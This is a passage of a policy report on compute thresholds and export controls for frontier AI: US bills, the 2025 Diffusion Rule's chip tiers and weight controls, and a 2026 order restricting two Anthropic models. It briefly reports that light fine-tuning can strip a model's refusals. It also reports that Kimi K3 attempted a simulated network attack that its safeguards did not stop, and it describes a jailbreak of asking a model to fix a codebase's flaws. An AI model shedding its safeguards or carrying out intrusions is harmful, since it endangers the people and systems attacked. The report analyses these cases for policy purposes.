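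The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action beyond its referral to committee that day. The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 and adds duties for larger developers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit. Once it reached $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would also have to hire a government-licensed organization to judge whether its safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

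The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. This power could be used to stop a training run, and no state law has anything like it. But the Secretary would have to find a danger, and could not act on the size of the run alone.

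In exchange, states could no longer impose their own duties on frontier developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an earlier draft by the same two lead sponsors would have preempted state laws for three years.

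Senators have been working on a separate bill. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators had not published a text, and the reported terms covered models with "the most advanced capabilities", which may or may not mean a compute threshold.

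### Fine-tuning and changes to the thresholds

Executive Order 14110 did not say whether later training counted toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, but the newer American laws do count it. SB 53 adds the compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces what worked, to that of the original run (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act use nearly the same wording. The EU also counts compute that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, but developers could argue that the Diffusion Rule did not.

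The right rule is less clear when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a startup downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with 10^22 more. The total is above New York's threshold, but the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. The startup has not, so the law appears not to apply to it. In the EU, the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally make the modifier responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is 3.3 × 10^24, about as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. Both approaches spare small companies a lot of paperwork, but a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests, and it would fall below both thresholds.

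The EU's threshold is the easiest to change. The Commission can raise or lower it through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York's new office will include recommendations in its annual reports starting in 2028.

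The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold by regulation, but not lower it. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though these make smaller training runs more capable and so are a reason to lower the threshold. California's lawmakers were more candid about this problem in the findings of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and may need another law.

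### How many models are above the thresholds?

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations has 33 entries and runs to about mid-2025. Only two have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative.

The true numbers were probably higher. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models exceeded the lower threshold, and it gives no figure for several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Where developers published too little, it often estimated compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so often only the developer knows whether a law applies to its model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for example, was estimated at 6.4 × 10^25 but could easily have been above 10^26.

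Of the 33 models on the list, 26 came from American companies, four from Chinese companies, two from France's Mistral and one from Saudi Aramco. On these estimates, a threshold of 10^26 reached only American developers in practice, although it was worded to apply to everyone, because both models above it were American. A threshold of 10^25 was low enough to include ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu. DeepSeek V3 was below both thresholds.

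Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates past trends to project about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028. Neither projection is an exact count of the products regulators would have to supervise, since Epoch AI counts a model and its fine-tuned versions once.

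A threshold tied to the largest training run would cover far fewer models. In Epoch AI's median scenario, developers release about 11 notable models in 2030 that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. That would suit an agency with a small staff, but a model could fall below the threshold when another developer trained a larger one, without becoming any safer.

### The White House accord and the Commission

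On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that it calls for internal controls, audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the audits are to be independent. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

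The accord goes further than the California and New York laws by calling for independent audits. But its commitments cover only the companies that signed, and no law punishes a company for breaking them, though a signatory that skips its audit may embarrass itself and the White House. The AI Act covers any company that offers a large enough model in Europe, including Chinese companies, whether or not the company has made any commitments. If a company refuses to assess the systemic risks of a model it sells there, the European Commission can fine it and take the model off the market.

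## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule: country tiers built around the training frontier

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is the most complete hybrid regime any government has issued. It limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, and BIS based the largest of those limits on how many chips a developer would need to train the most advanced models. It also required licenses to export the weights of the largest unpublished models. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but BIS abandoned the rule two days earlier. Evaluations of the rule therefore have to rely on its text, its calculations and the arguments about it, because there are no results to study.

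### A license requirement for the whole world

Before the rule, most companies outside China could buy Nvidia's best chips without a license, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. The main exceptions were in the Middle East and Central Asia, where BIS had required licenses since 2023, partly because it feared that Chinese customers would use the chips. The best-known case was G42, an Emirati AI company. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) describes how G42 got access to Nvidia chips only after months of negotiation, in which it agreed to divest from Chinese companies, remove its Huawei equipment and work with Microsoft. US officials liked the result but did not want to repeat the process for every country that wanted a large data center.

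The Diffusion Rule reversed the default by requiring a license to send any chip in the stricter export category to any country, including Canada and Britain. It then created exceptions so that most buyers didn't need to apply for one. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) interprets this as a way to gain leverage. By restricting everyone first and exempting some companies later, BIS could make data center owners track their chips and report the chips' locations.

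Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, thought the rule might reduce the number of licenses. He told ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Microsoft had needed a new license for each shipment to the Emirates, but one approval under the new rule would cover most of the world. His *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the rule as an attempt to use computing power to preserve American leadership, manage security risks and spread the benefits of AI.

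The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) similarly reasoned that every export of advanced chips or models increases the risk that someone will steal them or divert them to China, even if the buyer is trustworthy and the country is an ally. But it also recognized that foreign companies need large numbers of chips to get the full benefits of AI, and that American developers might need clusters abroad to keep their lead. BIS decided to control the largest clusters and let most other trade continue. It put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet, so a hospital in Kenya could use the best American model without owning any controlled chips.

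### Who was in each tier

BIS defined the country groups by list and paragraph number, but nearly everyone else called them tiers. The top tier was the United States plus Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies there could buy unlimited chips without a license once they signed a certification about how they would use them.

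BIS gave two criteria for the top tier. A country's government had to have taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and its business environment had to encourage companies to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. BIS did not explain how it had applied these criteria to each country.

BIS kept its presumption of denial for the bottom tier, which comprised Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5, including China, Russia and Iran.

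The middle tier contained all other countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. It included India, Israel, Singapore, Malaysia, Brazil, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It also included 19 of NATO's 32 members, among them Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier.

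The headquarters test stopped companies from moving up a tier by opening an office. To buy chips freely, a company, its headquarters and its ultimate parent's headquarters all had to be in top-tier countries, so a Polish company's German subsidiary did not qualify. It is less clear how BIS would have handled a license application from that subsidiary, because one clause gave a presumption of approval to any shipment to Germany, while another applied the middle tier's limits to any company with a Polish parent.

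### How many chips each buyer could get

Middle-tier countries could receive chips in four main ways:

| Route | Who could use it | Limit | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | Any buyer outside the bottom tier | 26.9 million TPP per year | About 1,700 |
| Individual license | Any buyer, within its country's allocation | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 | About 50,000 |
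| National validated end user | An approved company from any country outside the bottom tier | 633 million TPP, rising to 5,064 million, per company in each country | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user | An approved company with its headquarters in the top tier | A percentage of the company's own AI computing power | Depends on the company |

Nearly all the fixed limits convert to round numbers of H100s at about 15,825 TPP per chip. BIS appears to have chosen the chip counts first and then converted them to TPP.

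A country could hold more than its 790 million TPP allocation because BIS planned to count only the chips it licensed from 2025 onward. Chips that broke, or that their owner sold elsewhere, would stop counting. Small orders did not need a license, so they probably would not have counted either. A government could double its country's allocation to 1.58 billion TPP, or about 100,000 H100s, by giving the United States assurances that it would protect the chips. Once the allocation was full, BIS would deny further applications.

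Universal validated end users, or approved global operators, had no fixed limit on the number of chips. They could put at most 25% of their AI computing power outside the top tier, and at most 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least 50% in the United States. For example, an American company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep 500,000 at home and could have put 250,000 in the middle tier, including up to 70,000 in Malaysia, which is more than Malaysia's entire allocation. Because the limits were percentages, building more data centers in Virginia or Texas would have allowed the company to build more in Malaysia.

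SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* concluded that the rule made exports easier for a few large American cloud companies, naming Microsoft, Google and Amazon. These companies could deploy chips around the world with a single approval, while a middle-tier competitor needed a separate approval for each country.

### Keeping approved operators a year behind

The limits for national validated end users, or approved national operators, show most clearly how BIS tied chip access to the training frontier. BIS estimated how large a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models, and how fast that size would grow. It then set the limits "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind". The last column below is the time a company would need to reach 10^26 operations at 16 bits and 40% utilization, if it used all its chips on one training run:

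| Period | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 73 days |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 | 29 days |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 | 11 days |
| All of 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 9 days |

Moving the dates back a year gives BIS's implied forecast for the frontier, which was about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 270,000 at the end of 2025. The first number fits, because xAI had recently built a cluster of 100,000 H100s. But xAI said in February 2025 that it had doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips, which an approved national operator could not have matched until July 2026, about 17 months later. BIS had published a fixed three-year schedule, so the lag would be longer than a year if the frontier moved faster than expected and shorter if it moved more slowly.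 BIS said in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that it wanted to give companies predictability.

A White House official told reporters that American models were six to 18 months ahead of China's (Defense One, 2025). A partner that met every American security condition could still have ended up a year behind the United States, about as far behind as China was. This is a rough comparison because it compares cluster size with model quality, but it helps explain why American partners disliked the arrangement.

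BIS also defended the delay on safety grounds, expecting a staged spread of AI to give people time to study the dangers of each new generation and develop safeguards before the largest clusters were built around the world. If a new generation turned out to be dangerous, fewer people would be able to train models of that generation. But the Diffusion Rule did not require the first developer to look for dangers, or to wait if it found any. Executive Order 14110 did require American developers to share their test results, but President Trump revoked it five days after BIS published the Diffusion Rule. After that, the delay still protected the American lead, but its safety benefit depended on what American companies chose to do with the extra time.

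The one-year lag covered only approved national operators. Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described ambitious middle-tier countries as "deliberately kept a generation behind the frontier". BIS was less specific about the country allocations, which it said would reduce diversion, encourage companies to seek approval, and let buyers develop any models "short of the frontier".

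### One company's path through the rule

Suppose a cloud company with its headquarters in Kuala Lumpur wanted to start small and become one of the largest in Asia.

Its first order is for 1,000 H100s, or about 15.8 million TPP. That is below the annual limit of 26.9 million, so the seller does not need a license. The company certifies that it has not gone over the limit that year and will not pass the chips to a prohibited user, and the seller sends BIS the certificate. The company has to buy directly, because the exception does not cover sales through distributors. It also can't get a higher limit by ordering through subsidiaries, because BIS counts all purchases under the same ultimate parent together.

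The next order, for 10,000 chips, is too large for the exception, so the seller must apply for a license. The application includes a purchase order, which prevents anyone from reserving part of the allocation without a real sale. The order would use a fifth of Malaysia's three-year allocation. BIS presumes approval as long as there is room, but if other buyers have already taken most of the allocation, there may not be enough left for this order. Those buyers could include American companies, and Heim gave the example of Amazon getting there first.

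The company then plans a data center with 60,000 H100s, more than Malaysia's whole allocation. It therefore applies to become a national validated end user. Several US agencies review its security and its ties to the governments and militaries of bottom-tier countries. If they approve it, the company no longer needs a license for each order, and its chips stop counting against Malaysia's allocation. It can have 60,000 H100s from the second quarter of 2025 and 320,000 by 2027. To build in Thailand, it needs a second approval, with a separate limit of the same size.

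Under the rule, the company could not have obtained 400,000 chips in Malaysia before 2028. It might have tried to rent more from a German cloud company, but that provider would have had to promise not to let a middle-tier customer use chips bought without a license to train an unpublished model above the 10^26 threshold. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that the rule also barred national validated end users from using their own chips to build frontier models. The company could therefore have become very large by serving customers and training smaller models, but it would have needed American permission to train a frontier model.

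### Would the country allocation have worked?

In theory, a middle-tier country using its whole allocation at 40% utilization could have trained a model with 10^26 operations in 59 days. No publicly known model was that large when BIS published the rule. A training run the size of GPT-4's would have taken 12 days.

In practice it would have been harder, because the chips would have arrived over three years and gone to several buyers. A government could have bought the whole allocation for a single cluster, but BIS would have seen the purchase orders and could have attached conditions to the licenses.

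The largest training runs were also growing. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, and by Epoch AI's estimate of its size, the same cluster would have needed about nine months to train it. If the largest run had then grown fourfold each year, the cluster would have needed almost 12 years to match the largest run of early 2027. The allocation was therefore too generous to keep a determined government behind the frontier of January 2025, but it could have kept that government well behind the frontier of 2027.

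This holds only for a country with no approved operators. BIS allowed several national validated end users in one country, each with its own full limit, and their chips did not count toward the country's allocation. Two of them in Malaysia could have owned 640,000 H100s between them by 2027, and American operators could have added more. The country allocation limited only the chips going to companies that the US government had not approved, and it did not count their small orders. The one-year lag, where it applied, limited each company rather than the country as a whole.

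Whether a country is behind the frontier also matters less if the danger begins at a fixed level. BIS wrote that models trained with 10^26 operations would significantly lower the barriers to activities that threaten national security, yet it allowed each middle-tier country enough chips to train such a model in two months. Its control on model weights applied to transfers of finished models, not to training. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) adds that once one developer has demonstrated a capability, better hardware and algorithms make it cheaper for others to reproduce, so more people have a reason to acquire it. A country limited to a fixed number of chips can therefore stay behind the United States for years and still reach one dangerous capability after another.

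### The dispute over allies

The tiers offended friendly governments. Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania complained that the rule "risks creating artificial divisions in the EU Single Market", as quoted in Turkel's *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*. Their complaint was reasonable, because a German company that bought chips without a license had to promise not to pass them to a Polish company unless BIS agreed, although the single market exists to let the two trade freely.

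The limits also clashed with the EU's plans for five "gigafactories", which the European think tank interface says would each have at least 100,000 H100s' worth of chips. A gigafactory in Poland would have needed twice the country's standard allocation. The Polish government could have obtained the extra chips by giving Washington assurances, or the gigafactory's owner could have become an approved operator. Either route would have required permission that France did not need.

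ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* also objected that every middle-tier country got the same allocation regardless of size. That came to one H100 for every eight people in Iceland and one for every 29,000 in India. An equal limit makes sense if the only aim is to stop any country from building a frontier training cluster, because such a cluster needs the same number of chips everywhere. But the same chips also run AI models for users, and India has far more users than Iceland.

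Carnegie replied that the rule would have little effect on most countries, because few had both the ambition and the means to build very large AI data centers. That was probably true of Iceland, but it is less persuasive for India and Poland, where the complaint was partly about status. Harithas expected middle-tier countries to try to join the top tier or move closer to China, and said they might also form their own bloc.

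### Malaysia and diversion to China

The case for limits on Malaysia was stronger. Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis told ChinaTalk that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data center capacity over a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said much of it was for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant, described a Malaysian company building a data center with Nvidia across the street from one run by China's GDS.

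Malaysia's standard allocation of 50,000 H100s would have drawn about 63 megawatts before cooling and networking, or about 2% of the three gigawatts planned. Not all of the new capacity was for AI, and approved operators could have filled some of the rest. But a Malaysian company with no Chinese customers would have faced the same limit as one that rented most of its chips to ByteDance. The first company could have applied for approval, though this would have been easier for a large company with lawyers than for a small one. Goodrich expected many small operators in the middle tier to fail, and wondered whether some of them should have been building AI data centers at all.

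With Malaysia, officials mainly worried that Chinese companies would use the chips. They had the same worry about Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, but those countries also had enough money to build frontier clusters of their own. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed keeping limits only for countries that could overtake the United States, naming Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, and dealing with smuggling and cloud access separately. That would have placated Poland, but BIS would have had to find Chinese buyers in Malaysia through investigations, which the country allocation was partly meant to avoid.

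### Would buyers have turned to Huawei?

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hardest against the rule. Nvidia called it "sweeping overreach", and Oracle called it "by far history's worst government technology idea". Both stood to lose sales. Patel argued that top-tier buyers would not have taken all the chips that the middle tier could no longer buy, because the West was short of data center space.

The companies also argued that buyers who could not easily get American chips would turn to Chinese suppliers. Officials, who had debated this for a year according to Carnegie, replied that China did not have enough chips to export. Huawei did not appear to have built any data centers abroad with its own advanced AI chips, and China was stockpiling and smuggling Western chips for its own use. While the shortage lasted, any advanced chips Huawei sold to Malaysia would have reduced the supply for Chinese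 laboratories.

The officials' reply was convincing for 2025, but the allocations ran through 2027, and Carnegie warned that American leverage would shrink as China learned to make advanced chips in large numbers. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* praised the tiers for giving middle-tier companies a reason to leave the Chinese ecosystem, but also said the American advantage would not last forever. The German research institute MERICS compared the arrangement to Cold War controls on nuclear technology, with countries having to choose a side to get access. But a country that could buy good chips from China would have had less reason to accept American conditions.

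Nvidia also complained that officials had drafted the rule in secret, and other companies and industry groups called it poorly executed. According to Export Compliance Daily, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo replied that her department had consulted companies and lawmakers, but conceded that "no rule is perfect". The rule had support from both parties. Carnegie lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, among those who welcomed the rule's approach. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party urged the administration to go ahead with it.

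By May 2025, critics and supporters were arguing about what should replace the tiers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that separate deals with each country would require dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions, too many for the government's staff to handle. It predicted that the United States would either give away valuable technology for illusory trade concessions or accidentally block its own chip exports. BIS had written the rule partly to avoid repeating the G42 negotiations, and without the tiers it would need another way to avoid them.

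## Export controls on trained models

Chip limits cannot stop anyone from copying a model that already exists. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and several months, but the finished weights are a file. At 8 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. BIS therefore used the Diffusion Rule to control the weights of the largest models as well as the chips that train them.

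### Classification 4E091

The US Bureau of Industry and Security created export classification number 4E091 for the unpublished weights of AI models trained with 10^26 operations or more. It chose to control weights because a model produces meaningless output without them, and because anyone who holds them can more easily remove the safeguards that keep the model from helping with, for example, a chemical weapon. A thief could also copy the file indefinitely, so a theft could not be undone.

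BIS gave two reasons for the threshold. It expected models of that size to be more dangerous than earlier ones, and it thought it was too late to control smaller models because companies already stored them around the world and foreign developers offered their own. Officials had seen "concerning capabilities" in some of those smaller models but did not control them. The threshold therefore depended partly on which models BIS thought it could still control, and some models below it may also be dangerous.

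The number of training operations determined whether 4E091 covered a model, and access to a covered model's weights then depended on the recipient's country. An American company could send weights to its own data center in Malaysia without a license if the site met BIS's security standards. A Malaysian company needed a license, which BIS would probably have refused, even though Malaysian buyers could share 50,000 H100s under their country's allocation. Gibson Dunn's summary of the rule lists a presumption of denial for both the middle and bottom tiers, so the rule treated those two tiers almost the same for weights.

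The security standards, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, required companies to keep weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave them. If a connection was fast enough to extract the weights in six months or less, the company had to restrict it to a narrow, reviewed interface. For a one-terabyte model, this applied to any connection carrying more than about 63 kilobytes, or roughly 10,000 words of text, per second, and a popular chatbot sends out far more than that.

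Under US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The BIS rule also exempted permanent, regular employees of companies based in top-tier countries, so an Indian engineer at an American laboratory could have kept working on its models.

### Counting synthetic data

The Diffusion Rule excluded the "collection and curation" of training data from the count of a model's training operations, but this exclusion would not have covered all synthetic data. Under a technical note, if more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer would have had to add the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer would also have had to add the operations spent training that model.

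Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and keeps its weights private. It uses this model to write a fifth of the training data for a second model, which takes 3 × 10^25 operations. Neither run reaches the threshold, but the second model's official total includes the first model's operations and is at least 1.1 × 10^26, so 4E091 covers it. The note made it harder to pass a large model's abilities on to a smaller, uncontrolled one. Regulators would have struggled to enforce the note because only the developer knows where its training data came from.

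### How open models raised the threshold

The rule did not cover published weights, and it expressly allowed developers to publish. An American company would have needed a license to send controlled weights to the Brazilian government, but it could have posted the same weights online, where the Brazilian government could download them. BIS defended the exemption by pointing out that no known open model had been trained with 10^26 operations and that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It judged that the benefits of open models, such as letting small research groups study safety, outweighed their risks "for now".

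Companies could also modify a published model without bringing it under 4E091, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit. The control list set that limit at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the current threshold, whichever was higher. (BIS's explanation of the rule gave the first number as 2 × 10^25, apparently by mistake.)

A further exemption covered closed models that were weaker than the best open one. BIS reasoned that a hostile government would not bother to steal a model if it could download a better one. To apply the exemption, officials or the developer would identify the most capable published model using common benchmarks. They would then estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. The result gave the working threshold:

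**threshold = 10^26 or the operations needed to match the best open model, whichever is larger**

If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer need a license, even if nobody had shown that it was safe. BIS described the exemption as covering less powerful models, but the legal text compared training operations. A developer with better secret methods could therefore have used fewer operations to train a model that beat the best open one, and exported it without a license. BIS wrote that closed developers had such methods.

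The threshold also could not fall when algorithms improved. BIS wanted exporters to be certain that a new research paper would not bring an exempt model back under control. But suppose the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and researchers then publish a method that halves the compute needed. Matching that model now takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations, while the threshold stays at 3 × 10^26. A developer could train a much better model with just under 3 × 10^26 operations and not need a license.

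Tying the threshold to what is already available makes sense if the goal is to deny China capable models, because withholding a weaker model achieves little if China can download a stronger one. It makes less sense if the goal is to reduce risk, because the threshold doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is. Once someone publishes a dangerous model, controlling similar closed models may add little protection, but the rule did nothing to prevent the publication.

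Kimi K3, a Chinese model, shows how this could have worked. Moonshot AI announced it in July 2026 and planned to publish its weights that month. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that British and American government testers had the model attack a simulated corporate network. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten, with their safeguards turned off. If the Diffusion Rule had been in force, publishing Kimi K3 could have raised the threshold for American exports, even though the testers had just shown that the model could sometimes break into a network by itself.

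### Models trained outside the United States

BIS claimed authority over foreign models through a new foreign direct product rule, which treated a data center as a plant, controlled chips as a "major component" of that plant, and model weights as its product. Further training or compressing the model on uncontrolled chips did not remove it from US authority.

Suppose a Brazilian laboratory had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips in São Paulo. It could have kept the weights or sent them to a French company with secure storage. To give them to another Brazilian company, it would have needed a license from Washington, and BIS would have presumed denial. If the laboratory resented Washington's claim to control the weights, it could have avoided that control by publishing them, which required no permission and would have spread the model furthest.

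### The 2026 order on Mythos and Fable

BIS never used 4E091. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told officials in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Pillsbury, companies then had to decide for themselves how risky it was to ignore the rule. In June 2026, five months before the remote-access rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, the government controlled two trained models by other means.

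On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter about its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Such letters impose a license requirement on a particular company without a published rule. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the requirement applied to any location outside the United States and to all foreign persons, including those inside the country and those on Anthropic's own staff. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), relaying Bloomberg's account, added that the requirement applied "until further notice" and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

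Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to control access to a model as well as the model itself. The Diffusion Rule did not restrict using a model over the internet, but Lutnick's letter required a license for that too.

The order did not fit neatly within its legal basis. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the letter cited two authorities. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The essay notes that the regulation concerns particular countries, whereas the order applied to foreigners from every country, and that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The interim-control law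 seems to support a worldwide order better, but no court ruled on either authority before the order ended.

The government also did not say in the letter what the models had done. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, cites a Reuters report that officials feared use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed that someone had shown the government a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, but its explanation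 was more specific than the one Reuters reported.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that the permission covered those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick wrote that suitable safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases, but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a June 30 letter ended the license requirement for both models.

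### Why everyone lost access

Lutnick did not order a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. In principle, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, but it would have had to know who they were, and an email address, a credit card or an American internet connection does not establish nationality. A company in Ohio might share one account among citizens, green-card holders and engineers on temporary visas. Under the definition the Harvard essay cites, citizens and lawful residents could use the models and other people could not.

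Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people. A rushed identity check that wrongly admitted 1% of 100 million foreign users would have given a million people access without a license. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and disabled both models for all customers that night. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

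In practice, a rule about foreigners applied to everyone. This was the reverse of Executive Order 14110, which set a threshold without regard to nationality but applied only to US companies. If the models were dangerous in anyone's hands, the shutdown also protected against American criminals, but only because Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones. The letter's terms would have let those criminals keep their access.

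### A published threshold and a named model

| | Classification 4E091 | The June 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10^26 training operations or more | A decision about two named models |
| Notice | About four months | None |
| What needed a license | Transferring weights | Transferring the models or giving access to them |
| Companies in allied top-tier countries | Exempt if they stored the weights securely | Not exempt |
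| Foreign staff of US companies | Permanent employees exempt | Not exempt until the order was eased |
| Enforcement | None | 18 days |

A threshold lets developers plan, because they would know early whether 4E091 applied and could arrange secure storage or look for customers in exempt countries. Unlike a threshold, a named order can respond to evidence that appears after release. If the government really had found a serious jailbreak, 4E091 would not have helped, because foreigners could still have used the model over the internet.

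But the government used that flexibility badly. Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Officials published no standard, so other developers could not tell what would prompt a similar letter or what they would have to fix. Anthropic was also in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it. That does not show that the dispute influenced the letter, but a published standard would have made the suspicion easier to dismiss.

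Anthropic said that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases by frontier developers. It still supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Under such a process, the government could still act on evidence, and developers would know the test in advance.

The order also hurt allies more than 4E091 would have. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. They advise these countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open models as a backup. The order was meant to keep American AI from China's military, but it gave America's allies a reason to rely on Chinese AI, because Chinese companies now lead in open models.

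## Authorized data centers: chip access with conditions attached

A large data center receives chips in many shipments, often over several years. If each shipment needs its own license, a late decision can leave a finished building empty. Validated end user (VEU) authorization replaces those licenses with a single approval of the buyer. In return, the buyer accepts conditions that still apply after the chips arrive.

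BIS has run an authorization program since 2007 for companies in China and India, most of them in the chip industry, and extended it to data centers in October 2024. The program matters for hybrid regimes because its conditions apply inside the data center, so BIS could have used them to require safer training as well as to keep chips away from China.

### What the 2024 program required

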